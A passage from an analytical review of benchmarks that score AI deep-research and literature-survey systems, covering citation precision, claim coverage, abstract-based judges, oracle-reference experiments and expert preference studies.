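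Li and colleagues describe two very different citation failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro linked a claim about counting bus passengers to a page that does not exist. OpenAI's product correctly described a method for training models to write database queries and linked to the right paper, but credited the work to Kulkarni, who is not one of its authors. A reader could easily correct the wrong name using the linked paper, but has no source to check for the bus passenger claim. The match rate doesn't reflect this difference because each statement either passes or fails.

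The six verdicts in the vote on uncited claims are less independent than they look, because they all come from two models in the same family, which may share the same mistakes. Both models were also among the systems being tested, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score. Li and colleagues don't report how ties are handled or how often human checkers agreed with the vote. Even when the vote correctly finds that a claim is true, a reader of the report still has no source for it.

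### One source or several

Experts often put several citations after one sentence. Sometimes each source supports a different part of it. Suppose a report states that a method is faster than its rivals and needs less data, and cites one paper on speed and another on data. Both citations are useful, but the benchmarks may score them differently:

- ReportBench copies the sentence once for each link and checks each copy against one paper. If the judge expects the paper to support the whole sentence, both copies fail.
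- DeepScholar-bench defines a citation as precise if it supports at least one claim in the sentence, so both should pass. However, the published prompt asks whether the references support "all aspects of the claim", so the result depends on whether the sentence is first split into separate claims.
- *InsightRAG* (2026), which evaluates AI-written surveys, accepts a citation if it supports the claim alone, or if the group supports the claim and would no longer do so without it. Both papers pass.

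Citing just one representative source can also lower a report's score, even though most readers would be satisfied with one good source. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measure *citation thoroughness*, which is the number of accurate citations a report makes divided by the number it could have made from its listed sources. If six of those sources support a statement and the report cites one of them, it scores 100% for accuracy on that statement but only 17% for thoroughness.

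On 27 August 2025, GPT-5's deep research mode averaged 1.4 citations per statement and had a thoroughness of 87.5%. Gemini's averaged 0.2 and had a thoroughness of 27.1%. Accuracy differed less, at 79.1% for GPT-5 and 50.3% for Gemini (40.3% in the paper's text). These results come from debate questions and specialists' questions, not literature surveys. The LLM judge's decisions about whether sources supported claims also correlated with human decisions at only 0.62, so moderate differences between products deserve little weight.

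### Citation precision and claim coverage in DeepScholar-bench

Patel and colleagues score support in two ways:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support a claim in their sentence}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{claim coverage} = \frac{\text{sentences that nearby sources fully support}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

A source counts as "nearby" if it is cited within $w$ sentences of the sentence being checked. At $w=0$, only sources cited in that sentence count. The published scores use $w=1$, which also counts sources cited in the sentences immediately before and after. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences and a single citation at the end, to a paper that supports all three. Coverage is one-third at $w=0$, two-thirds at $w=1$ and 100% at $w=2$.

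The window allows for the common habit of citing once for several sentences. Patel and colleagues tried windows of up to five sentences, and coverage rose for every system. They preferred a narrow window because a reader will struggle to connect a claim to a citation five sentences away.

They also treat the abstract in the prompt as cited by every sentence. This avoids penalising a report for restating what the user supplied, but some sentences can then count as covered without any citation.

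| Text (June 2025 set) | Citation precision | Claim coverage | Sentences | Citations in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sections (manual estimate) | 0.900 | 0.850 | 28 | 27 |
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | 0.399 | 0.138 | 74 | 6 |
| Search agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.498 | 0.470 | 16 | 61 |
| Search agent, o3 | 0.425 | 0.495 | 24 | 16 |
| Search agent, Claude Opus 4 | 0.701 | 0.760 | 27 | 8 |
| DeepScholar-ref, GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.824 | 0.760 | 70 | 42 |
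| DeepScholar-ref, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 | 0.944 | 0.895 | 72 | 40 |
| DeepScholar-ref, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.904 | 0.937 | 86 | 63 |
| OpenScholar, Llama 4 Scout | 0.010 | 0.138 | 26 | 19 |

OpenAI's very low coverage is largely due to how few citations its report has for its length. With $w=1$, each citation can cover at most three sentences, so six citations can cover at most 18 of the 74 sentences, or about 24%. Even perfect sources would have left the rest uncovered, unless the abstract supported them. A short reference list limits recall in a similar way, but here a longer report also lowers the limit.

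Some of OpenAI's 0.138 coverage may not come from citations. OpenScholar had the same coverage, but only 1% of its citations counted as supporting anything, probably because its sources lacked recognisable links. The abstract therefore probably supported OpenScholar's covered sentences, and it could also have supported many of OpenAI's.

The six citations are also surprising because OpenAI's product, which used o3 as well, averaged 88 cited statements per report in ReportBench. The two benchmarks count different things, but the gap is so large that the API setup in DeepScholar-bench probably changed how the system cited its sources. The system's reports there also contained 17 different references on average, so most of these were either listed at the end or in a format that the program did not count as in-text citations. The score of 0.138 is therefore poor evidence of how well the ordinary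 product supported its claims.

Frequent citation doesn't guarantee that sources support the text. The GPT-4.1 search agent made almost four citations per sentence, but its sources fully supported fewer than half of its sentences. The Claude agent's sources fully supported 76% of its sentences, with eight citations in the whole text. Those sources may have fitted the text better, but the scoring window also helped. It lets each citation count for up to three sentences, so eight well-spaced citations can reach 24 of the 27.

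DeepScholar-ref, the team's own pipeline, scored lower on the November set. With GPT-4.1 and o3, its citation precision fell from 0.824 to 0.563 and its claim coverage from 0.760 to 0.578. The o3 search agent's scores changed much less, so the pipeline's lead over it narrowed considerably.

### Why automatic checks underrate human writing

Two versions of DeepScholar-ref scored above the human estimates on both measures, but this doesn't show that they support their claims better than researchers do. Patel and colleagues can record the exact passage an AI system received from each source, and the judge checks the system's sentence against that passage. Nobody has a comparable record of which passage a human author had in mind, so the automatic check compares human-written sentences with the cited paper's title and abstract.

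A judge that checks citations only against abstracts can mark accurate ones as unsupported. For example, if an author cites a paper for a failed experiment described on its ninth page, the abstract probably doesn't mention the failure. A pipeline that writes only from abstracts rarely has this problem, because it paraphrases the same text the judge checks, but it also can't report details that appear only in the body of a paper.

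Patel and colleagues recognised that the automatic scores for human writing were too low and replaced them with estimates from a manual check, 0.900 for citation precision and 0.850 for claim coverage. They call the sample small but do not give its size, so the difference between 0.900 and the pipeline's best score of 0.944 may be due to chance. The judge also makes mistakes, since it agreed with human annotators 80% of the time on whether a source supports a claim.

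The same bias affects other suites that rely on abstracts, including SurGE. *InsightRAG* gives its judge even less, usually just a title, web address or other catalogue details, and tells it to treat a missing entry as unsupported unless another source is sufficient. Such a test will often reject a specific claim from the body of a paper but accept a vague sentence that echoes the title. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* retrieves the linked page, but a small model summarises it before the judge reads it, and the summary can still omit the relevant detail.

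## Does matching the expert's references show good synthesis?

A high reference score would be a sign of good synthesis if systems that cite more of the expert's references also wrote better syntheses. Testing this requires a separate measure of synthesis quality, ideally one that isn't based on the same expert text. Otherwise a report could score well on both measures just by resembling that text.

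The most direct experiment so far gave a system the expert's references and measured what else improved. Two studies with human experts add evidence about what readers value in an answer, but neither measured overlap with an expert's references.

### Giving a system the expert's references

In an oracle retrieval experiment, the system receives the expert's references instead of searching for them. Patel and colleagues ran one on the June 2025 set with their pipeline, DeepScholar-ref. They supplied only the core references on arXiv in one version and all the core references in the other. They compared these with three ordinary searches and ran each setup with two writing models, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4.

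| Writing model | Source of the papers | Reference coverage | Nugget coverage | Organisation | Citation precision | Claim coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | arXiv search | 0.152 | 0.307 | 0.698 | 0.944 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Parallel (web search) | 0.160 | 0.444 | 0.865 | 0.846 | 0.781 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Tavily (web search) | 0.070 | 0.327 | 0.929 | 0.711 | 0.578 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Core references on arXiv | 1.000 | 0.487 | 0.782 | 0.955 | 0.899 |
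| Claude Opus 4 | All core references | 1.000 | 0.528 | 0.778 | 0.941 | 0.828 |
| Llama 4 | arXiv search | 0.103 | 0.241 | 0.206 | 0.674 | 0.851 |
| Llama 4 | Parallel (web search) | 0.114 | 0.265 | 0.246 | 0.223 | 0.543 |
| Llama 4 | Tavily (web search) | 0.030 | 0.229 | 0.111 | 0.442 | 0.676 |
| Llama 4 | Core references on arXiv | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.202 | 0.658 | 0.868 |
| Llama 4 | All core references | 1.000 | 0.350 | 0.198 | 0.796 | 0.890 |

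Giving Claude every core reference raised its nugget coverage from 0.307 to 0.528, but its reports still left out nearly half of the facts in the expert's section. Llama 4 gained about half as much, from 0.241 to 0.350. Even with every core reference, it covered fewer of the expert's facts than Claude did with the papers Parallel found.

The references made much less difference to how well the reports were organised. Claude's organisation score rose from 0.698 to 0.778, a smaller gain than from either web search service, and Llama 4's fell slightly. Claude's citation precision hardly changed and its claim coverage fell. Llama 4's citation precision improved only when it received all the core references.

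The benchmark's summary score, however, rose from 0.286 to 0.808 when the Claude pipeline was given the core references on arXiv. Patel and colleagues calculate this score as the geometric mean of their seven measures (the seventh root of their product), and no system scored above 0.31 in the main tests. Most of the gain comes from reference coverage and document importance, the two measures on which supplying those references guarantees a perfect score. A geometric mean of the other five, which is not in the paper, rises only from 0.64 to 0.74.

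The Claude baseline may also contain an error, because its published scores for nugget coverage (0.307) and organisation (0.698) are the same as those of the Claude search agent, a different system. This could be a coincidence, but a copying mistake would change the size of Claude's gain. The Llama 4 results show the same pattern and don't have this problem.

### Why the gain is hard to interpret

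The references probably help less than the experiment suggests. The nuggets come from the same expert section as the references, and many probably describe what a particular paper did. A system without that paper is unlikely to state such a fact, even if it covers the rest of the field well.

The list also shows how the authors saw their subject. Suppose a paper on fiscal policy cites four works on simulated economies and three on tax avoidance. A system given these seven papers can infer that the section should discuss both topics, which might not be clear from the abstract. Some of the gain could therefore come from information about the section's scope, which a sentence in the prompt might have provided without any references.

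Other features of the experiment lower the score. The pipeline received only the core references, while the nuggets come from the whole section, including the parts about works that the judge considered dispensable. The pipeline's published code ranks papers by their abstracts, so the writing model probably saw little else and may have had no way of knowing nuggets that came from the body of a paper. Partly supported nuggets also receive no credit.

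These limits make it hard to tell how much of the remaining 47% is due to poor writing. The experiment does show that search isn't the only obstacle, because Claude covered about 50% more facts than Llama 4 when both were given the same references.

### More of the facts without more of the references

The results with Parallel are the strongest evidence against treating reference coverage as a measure of synthesis. When Claude searched with Parallel instead of arXiv's search, nugget coverage rose from 0.307 to 0.444, more than 60% of the gain from having every core reference. Reference coverage rose only from 0.152 to 0.160, or about one more core reference in every eleven reports.

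The simplest explanation is that other sources contain the same facts. A later paper often summarises an earlier one, and a system that cites only the later one can still report the finding correctly. Researchers may object that this credits the wrong people, but the reader still learns the fact.

Parallel may also have returned longer or more informative extracts than arXiv, which would give the model more facts per paper. In that case, we can infer little from the improvement about which papers Parallel found.

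The search may also have found the expert's own related-work section. Patel and colleagues limit results by date, but conferences had already accepted the papers in this set, so a copy of a paper could have been online before its arXiv version and passed the date limit. The system could then have taken facts from the related-work section in that copy while linking only to the copy, which would produce high nugget coverage and low reference coverage.

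Llama 4's results are some evidence against widespread leakage. It gained only 0.024 from Parallel, although even a weak model should be able to repeat facts from a section included in its search results. However, each model writes its own search queries, so the two models may have received different pages. Searching the retrieved text for passages from the 63 papers would show whether leakage was the cause.

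The result with Tavily is similar but weaker. With Claude, Tavily found less than half as many core references as arXiv's search did, yet nugget coverage was 0.02 higher. That difference is too small to show that Tavily was better, but finding so many fewer core references did not visibly reduce coverage.

### Do the measures rank systems in the same order?

Reference coverage can be used to rank systems if it puts them in roughly the order that a better measure would, even if it doesn't cause good writing. The main results cover 14 systems from mid-2025 or earlier, and the table gives the ranks of eight of them. STORM is an open-source system that writes Wikipedia-style articles.

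| System | Reference coverage | Nugget coverage | Citation precision | Claim coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | 1 | 1 | 10 | 13 (tied) |
| DeepScholar-ref, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepScholar-ref, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 6 (tied) | 1 | 3 |
| Search agent, Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 6 (tied) | 5 | 5 (tied) |
| DeepScholar-ref, Llama 4 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
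| Search agent, GPT-4.1 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| OpenScholar, Llama 4 | 13 | 8 | 14 | 13 (tied) |
| STORM, Llama 4 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 7 |

Spearman correlations measure how similar two rankings are, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The figures below use all 14 systems and are not in the paper.

| Measure compared with reference coverage | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Nugget coverage | 0.87 |
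| Organisation | 0.86 |
| Citation precision | 0.69 |
| Claim coverage | 0.42 |

The first two correlations are high, which supports a modest use of reference coverage. A buyer who chose between systems by that score alone would usually pick the one that also covers more of the expert's facts and writes better-organised text.

Systems that found more of the expert's references wrote better-organised reports, but supplying all the references made little difference to organisation when the model stayed the same. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that finding the references improves the report. Stronger models probably write both better search queries and clearer prose.

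The same problem affects nugget coverage. Five of the 14 systems run on Llama 4, so comparing only those removes the differences between models. Their correlation is only 0.30, but it rises to 0.80 without OpenScholar, whose reference score is probably too low because of missing links. The correlation depends too heavily on one system to settle the question.

The correlation with claim coverage is just as fragile. OpenAI's system ranked first on references and joint last on claim coverage, perhaps because of how it formatted its citations. Leaving that system out raises the correlation from 0.42 to 0.74.

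The 14 systems are also far from independent. Five are versions of DeepScholar-ref and five are the same search agent with different models, so they provide less evidence than 14 separate systems would. The published averages also don't show whether a single system writes better reports when it cites more of the core references. For example, if some of o3's reports cite 30% of the core references and others cite none, we would need to compare how well the two groups are written, after allowing for how difficult each paper is.

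### When experts preferred the AI answer

Scoring by nuggets or references treats the expert's text as the best possible result, so a system can't get credit for improving on it. Asai and colleagues tested whether this assumption is reasonable by asking specialists to compare AI answers with the 108 expert-written answers in ScholarQABench.

Sixteen specialists in computer science, physics and biomedicine compared AI answers with expert answers. They saw one of each side by side, scored both, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Twelve of the specialists had also written answers, but nobody judged answers to their own questions. One to three people judged each pair and spent about five minutes on it. Where several people judged the same pair, their agreement was 0.68, or 0.70 when ties were merged.

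The table shows the results from 2024. The last column is an F1 score that combines two measures of citation support. Asai and colleagues calculated it automatically on the same question set.

| System (2024) | AI answer preferred | Tie | Expert answer preferred | Citation support (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 0.7% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 42.8% |
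| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 37.5% |

OpenScholar with GPT-4o clearly beat the expert answers. OpenScholar-8B, which uses a small open model, also won more often than it lost, but with 108 questions a lead that size could be due to chance. A Nature Asia press release (2026) on the *Nature* version of the paper gives a similar range, with OpenScholar's answers more helpful than the experts' around 50% to 70% of the time. It also repeats the researchers' warning that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

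The advantage came mainly from covering more material. On a five-point scale, OpenScholar-8B scored 0.7 higher than the experts for coverage and 0.3 lower for organisation, and readers still tended to prefer it. GPT-4o without search was better organised than the experts but covered slightly less, and readers usually preferred the experts' answers.

A key made from the expert's answer gives no credit for correct, useful facts that the expert left out. If the expert's answer contains ten facts and a system reports seven of them plus eight other correct and useful ones, its nugget coverage is 70%, although many readers would choose the system's answer.

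However, survey authors usually spend far longer than the hour or so spent on each of these answers, and reviewers check their work. The study shows that an answer a qualified person writes in an hour is a poor upper limit for an AI system, but readers might still prefer a good survey article to OpenScholar's answers.

### What the readers noticed

Citations seem to have played a small part in these preferences. Asai and colleagues analysed 59 of the experts' explanations for their choices. Coverage came up in 29%, relevance in 23%, organisation in 12% and citations in 9%, or about five explanations. The citations category included whether an answer cited the field's key papers.

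Some experts complained that OpenScholar suggested papers that were outdated or less relevant than more representative work. A system can therefore win most comparisons despite having a fault that reference matching is supposed to detect.

In five minutes, an expert can notice that an answer is thorough but can't find out which papers it has missed or check many of its sources. Experts' preferences therefore don't necessarily show that references matter less than benchmark makers think. GPT-4o's results suggest that this limitation is serious, since experts preferred its answer in almost a third of comparisons even though it invented most of its citations. Preference is a weak standard for citations, though a reasonable one for whether an answer is useful to read.

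Readers' ratings of the expert answers also depended on which system's answers they were compared with. The published differences imply that readers found about 84% of the expert answers useful when comparing them with GPT-4o's, but only about 58% of the same answers useful when comparing them with those from OpenScholar with GPT-4o. Different readers may account for some of the change, but a good answer probably also made the one beside it look worse.

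### Does length explain the preference?

OpenScholar's answers were longer than the experts', 2.0 times as long for the 8B version and 2.4 times for the GPT-4o version, so readers may simply have rewarded length. To test this, Asai and colleagues took 50 questions and had GPT-4o condense the GPT-4o version's answers to about 333 words, close to the length of the expert answers.

Experts preferred the shortened answers or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full versions, so the length of the answers explains little of the result. But the test combines wins with ties, so the share of outright wins may have fallen, and it didn't include OpenScholar-8B. The system also still had the advantage of gathering more material first, because a summary of a long answer is denser than a text written at that length.

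Length has a clearer effect on rubric scores. Yifei and colleagues removed the 250-word limit for 225 of ResearchQA's questions. Perplexity's deep research product then wrote 1,431 words on average instead of 267, and its coverage rose from 76.2% to 85.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research wrote roughly twice as much, and its coverage rose from 72.2% to 78.9%. Claude 4 Sonnet with web search wrote almost 50% more but gained only 1.2 points.

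Across the deep research systems, coverage increased with report length up to about 2,000 words. A benchmark that scores only what a report includes will give longer reports higher scores even if a reader would prefer two pages to four, so comparisons between systems need a common length limit.

### Whether a checklist predicts expert preference

ResearchQA tests more directly whether an answer key from a survey helps identify the better answer. Yifei and colleagues had experts compare pairs of answers from two search-based systems, one using GPT-4.1 mini and the other Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then checked how often an LLM judge chose the same answer as most of the experts.

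GPT-4.1 mini agreed with the experts 71% of the time without a rubric and 74% with one. Experts agreed with one another 84% of the time, so the rubric closed about a quarter of the gap between the model and the experts. Choosing at random would give about 50% agreement.

The 74% comes from a judge that uses the rubric and its own preference together. It compares the two answers twice, in both orders, and gives 4 points for each win. It then adds the marks for the rubric items, each worth 0 to 4:

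$$\text{score} = 4 \times \text{direct wins} + \text{sum of rubric marks}$$

Winning both direct comparisons adds 8 points, as much as fully covering two rubric items. If answer A wins both and gets 14 rubric marks, it beats an answer B that gets 20 rubric marks, by 22 to 20. If B had 24 rubric marks, it would win despite losing both comparisons.

The score mixes the two, so the 74% doesn't show how well rubric coverage would do by itself. Still, the rubrics contain some information the judge lacked, and they helped in seven of the eight fields tested. The judge's marks for individual items correlated at 0.63 with the experts' marks, so a more accurate judge might get more out of the same rubrics.

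Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with the provider's web search and one without any search, covered almost the same share of rubric items. But their ratings in a tournament that used the combined judge imply that the version without search would win about 84% of direct contests. Because their coverage was so similar, the judge's direct preference probably accounts for most of that advantage. Style may have influenced that preference, and no expert checked this comparison.

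This evidence supports content checklists more than reference lists. Few of ResearchQA's rubric items require a particular paper, and Yifei and colleagues did not test whether those few items alone predict which answer experts prefer.

Even a good rubric reflects the judgment of the expert who wrote it. For ten of ScholarQABench's computer science questions, Asai and colleagues had two experts write separate rubrics and used each one to score the same four AI services. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.79, which fell to about 0.60 without the general criteria, such as length and use of citations, that are the same for every question. These estimates are rough because each correlation rests on only four services. Still, the choice of expert changed how the services compared, even though both experts wrote their rubrics for the same questions. The choice would probably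 matter more with a published survey, whose author was not trying to answer the benchmark's question.
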